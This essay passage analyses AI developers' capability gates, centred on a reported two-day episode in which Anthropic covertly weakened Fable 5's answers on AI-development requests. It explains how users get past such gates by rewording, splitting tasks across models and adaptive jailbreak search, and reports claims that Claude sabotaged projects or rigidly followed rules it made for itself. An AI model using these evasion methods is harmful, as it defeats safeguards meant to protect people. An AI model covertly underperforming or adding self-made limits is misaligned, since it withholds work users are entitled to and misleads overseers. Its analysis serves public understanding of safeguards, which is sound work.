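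Nobody outside the companies can say how well distillation gates work, and Anthropic's launch post gives no catch rate. Experts disagree about how much capability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum from April stated that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer consistently holds, citing the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1 as an example. If Lebovic is right, a distiller who gets past the gate may eventually raise the highest level of capability available to everyone.

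### Sharing signals between companies

When a user splits a task between two companies' closed models, each company sees only part of the evidence. One company may see a harmless question about milk and acid, while the other sees a request for paneer that its model refused. The companies could link the two requests by comparing payment details or network addresses. But they would be sharing customers' data on weak evidence, since most people a gate flags have done nothing wrong.

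Companies can share techniques with much less risk to privacy. If one finds a new jailbreak, the others can train their gates on it without learning who used it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a March 2025 information-sharing agreement, a February 2026 progress update on sharing "threats and vulnerabilities", and a brief on distillation from the same month. Meserole told Congress in June that the sharing mechanism was the first of its kind. The Forum doesn't appear to have published figures on how many jailbreaks, distillation attempts or split tasks it has helped to stop.

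Sharing also covers only the developers that take part. The six members that Meserole named do not include Z.ai or xAI, the developer of Grok. Even if both joined, sharing would not reveal the half of a task that someone had done on a downloaded model.

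## Whether hiding the suppression makes it harder to get around

Users who can see when the gate activates know which of their attempts failed. A developer can withhold that information by weakening the answer without telling the user. Anthropic tried this with one of Fable 5's gates and dropped the practice within two days.

### Two days in June

In its launch post of June 9, Anthropic listed three gated subjects and promised to tell users about every fallback. The fourth subject, frontier AI development, appeared only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, preserves the original passage. When a request triggered this gate, Fable 5 still answered, but the system weakened the answer with an added instruction, a steering vector or extra weights, without notifying the user.

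Anthropic estimated that the gate would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If all the affected requests came from them and they sent an average amount of traffic, the gate would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more than average, so the real share was probably lower.

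Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban does little to stop companies willing to break it.

Researchers began protesting within hours. Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card the next day.

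### What a visible block gives away

The essay presents a security case for hiding the suppression. Many automated jailbreak methods, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, send a large number of requests and learn from each result. Hiding the suppression replaces a clear sign of failure, the notice that the gate fired, with a slightly worse answer that is harder to recognize as a failure.

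In Sun and colleagues' tests of split tasks, an attacker that adapted to which requests went through succeeded about twice as often as one that never adapted. Those tests used visible blocks, so they don't show how much of that advantage a hidden gate would remove.

A hidden gate can't remove all of it, because the user can still see whether the work succeeds. Suppose the developer hides the gate for the cheese ban, and the full model's paneer recipe fails 20% of the time anyway. A cook starts out thinking it equally likely that the gate is weakening the recipes and that it isn't. If failures are independent, the cook should draw these conclusions from them:

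| Failure rate of weakened recipes | Success withheld | Chance of weakening after one failure | After three failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 56% | 66% |
| 60% | 40 points | 75% | 96% |
| 95% | 75 points | 83% | 99% |

Hiding the suppression does slow the cook down, because the cook would have noticed a visible block on the first attempt. But if the developer weakens the model mildly enough to go unnoticed, the cook still gets a recipe that usually works. If the developer withholds most of the ability, a few failures are enough to make the cook strongly suspicious.

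Readers of the essay disagreed about how much hiding the suppression would slow a serious adversary. One argued that a well-resourced team would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because a team that had never seen Fable's best work on AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with. If the model produces a brilliant idea only occasionally, the team can learn little from a run of merely competent answers, and the extra requests needed to be sure might attract Anthropic's attention.

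Whether hiding the suppression helps probably depends on the task. A programmer can measure whether new code makes training faster, but may have no quick way to tell whether the model could have given a better research idea. Comparing the model's answer with another model's helps only if the other model is roughly as good.

### Secrecy in place of a safety margin

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's full explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

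Secrecy replaced part of the safety margin. A developer has to set the threshold well inside the harmless requests if users can find the edge of a gate, but can otherwise set it closer to the restricted ones and bother fewer people. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the gate depend on the secret, because once somebody has worked out where a narrow gate fires, there is little margin left to stop them.

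The essay's author asks why Anthropic didn't also hide the gates on more dangerous subjects if hiding makes them more robust. One reason for caution is that hidden mistakes could do more harm there. For example, a hidden cyber gate that fired by mistake could leave a defender with a fluent report that omits a serious flaw.

### What hiding does against each route

Hiding the suppression makes no difference when the gate doesn't fire. Disguise and decomposition are both meant to keep it from firing, so secrecy can only slow down the search for a method that works. It doesn't hinder a user who already has one, including one copied from somebody else. Some users would hardly need to search, because a task that splits as cleanly as those in DecompBench would seldom trigger the gate, hidden or not.

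Hiding the suppression is more useful when the gate catches one step out of several. Suppose it fires on the cheesemaker's question about straining. If the block is visible, the cook knows which question to reword. If it is hidden, the cook gets four plausible answers, one of them subtly wrong, and learns only that the paneer has failed. Finding the bad step could take several more attempts. The advantage is smaller in programming, where the user can often test each piece of code separately.

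Hiding the suppression does little against a user who also uses other models, because the user can compare Fable's answers with those from another model. If the suppression makes Fable worse than the best ungated model, the user can switch to that model even without knowing why Fable did badly.

### Errors that nobody can report

Users can complain about a visible false positive. According to the essay, such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and nobody can report a mistake they don't know about. The gate could also expand to more subjects without users noticing, because they couldn't tell a wider gate from a general decline in the model.

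Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the biology gate and caused a downgrade on June 10, during launch week, but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. The article doesn't establish that a complaint led to the fix, but the reporter could notice the error only because Fable 5 announced the fallback.

After the reversal, a reader of the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The mistaken switch seems to have done the reader little harm, but without the notice Anthropic would never have heard about it.

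Outside testers need the notices too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. A tester who sees the fallbacks can count them and has a good idea why the scores differ. If the weakening were hidden, the tester would see a lower score without knowing why.

### Doubt about every answer

Hiding also affects people whom the gate never touches. An honest user might take Anthropic's 0.03% as the chance that the gate is weakening their work. Using the 60% failure rate from the table, three failures in a row raise that chance to only about 0.8%. The failures are almost certainly ordinary mistakes, but the user cannot confirm this. An attacker who deliberately asks about the restricted subject starts with a much higher probability, so they can recognise hidden weakening sooner than someone the gate catches by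 accident.

Worry about the suppression can affect many more people than the suppression itself does. The essay's author spoke to many friends in AI safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the gate, which made them very hesitant to use Fable.

This could outweigh the benefit of a narrow gate. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, and users spend an extra minute checking each answer to 3% of them for deliberate weakening. That wastes 500 hours a day. A visible gate that flagged ten times as many requests as the hidden one, or 3,000 a day, would waste as much time only if it delayed users by ten minutes per flagged request. These numbers are invented, but they show why a gate with fewer false positives isn't necessarily less disruptive.

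Trust in Anthropic was also already low. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls developers' complaints earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had made it worse.

The secrecy was also in tension with Anthropic's own safety work. Its system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude model might undermine research at other AI companies. A researcher at one of those companies might not be able to tell such a model from one that Anthropic had secretly weakened.

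### Objections to the secrecy and to the restriction

The critics had different objections. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned". After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said it had not fully restored trust.

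Other commentators thought a company could reasonably stop rivals from using its product to build competing models, as long as users always knew which model they were getting.

Some critics thought a visible gate solved only part of the problem. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development entirely. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

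Making the fallback visible lets researchers see what they are losing and take the work elsewhere. It doesn't answer Howard's or Neyshabur's objections, because researchers still don't get the strong model's help.

### Signs of distress in the model

Anthropic also raised a concern about the model's possible welfare in section 7.6 of the card. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The company then tracked this through outward signs and probes of the model's activations, and found no more of it in the launched version than in the unmodified model.

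Anthropic also interviewed Claude models about the plan and gave them internal documents on how the safeguard worked. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some concerns about it. Whether these responses reflect any experience is an open question, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

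A model that keeps failing to reason, as the prototypes did, is easy to recognise as impaired. Anthropic would therefore have needed a gentler method to keep the safeguard hidden, whatever it concluded about welfare.

### The price of the visible gate

Anthropic warned that the change would bring more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but it didn't say how many. The system card's original passage gave the 0.03% estimate, while the revised one says only that the gate "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". The launch figure of under 5% of sessions with a fallback doesn't cover this gate, because Anthropic published it while the gate was still hidden and caused no fallbacks.

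The burden on users therefore remains unknown. If the visible gate flagged ten times as much traffic as the hidden one, it would still affect only 0.3% of requests. People who work on AI would bear most of that burden, just as biologists did with the biology gate.

### Accusations of sabotage in November

In late November, when the hidden gate was no longer in place, users still accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who compared a model trained with Claude's help for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. The developer then had Gemini review other projects, and it reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow down the developer's tools.

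Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged that the hidden safeguards in June were a mistake, which lasted two days. Levytam (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that Anthropic attributes some of the recent cases to excessive caution. Arbus explained that Claude can stick too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks, and that this also happens outside machine learning.

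The users' evidence is weak. Comparing two models on one project can show that one did worse, but not whether it was deliberately weakened, made an ordinary mistake, or faced a better competitor. Some accusers relied on Claude's admissions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, cites the software developer Drew Breunig's reply that questioning a model proves nothing, because models almost always apologise even when they made the right choice.

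Anthropic's denial is also hard to check from outside, so these reports neither establish nor rule out a second case of hidden, gated weakening at Anthropic or any other developer.

Anthropic openly limits Fable 5.2 in some of the research skills that most directly speed up AI development. Arbus said this reduces the model's ability but does not secretly sabotage anyone's work. He referred to "training changes", which suggests the limit is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on a gate. If so, there is no detector to evade by rewording or splitting a request. Users know about the limit in general, but they aren't told when it makes a particular answer worse.
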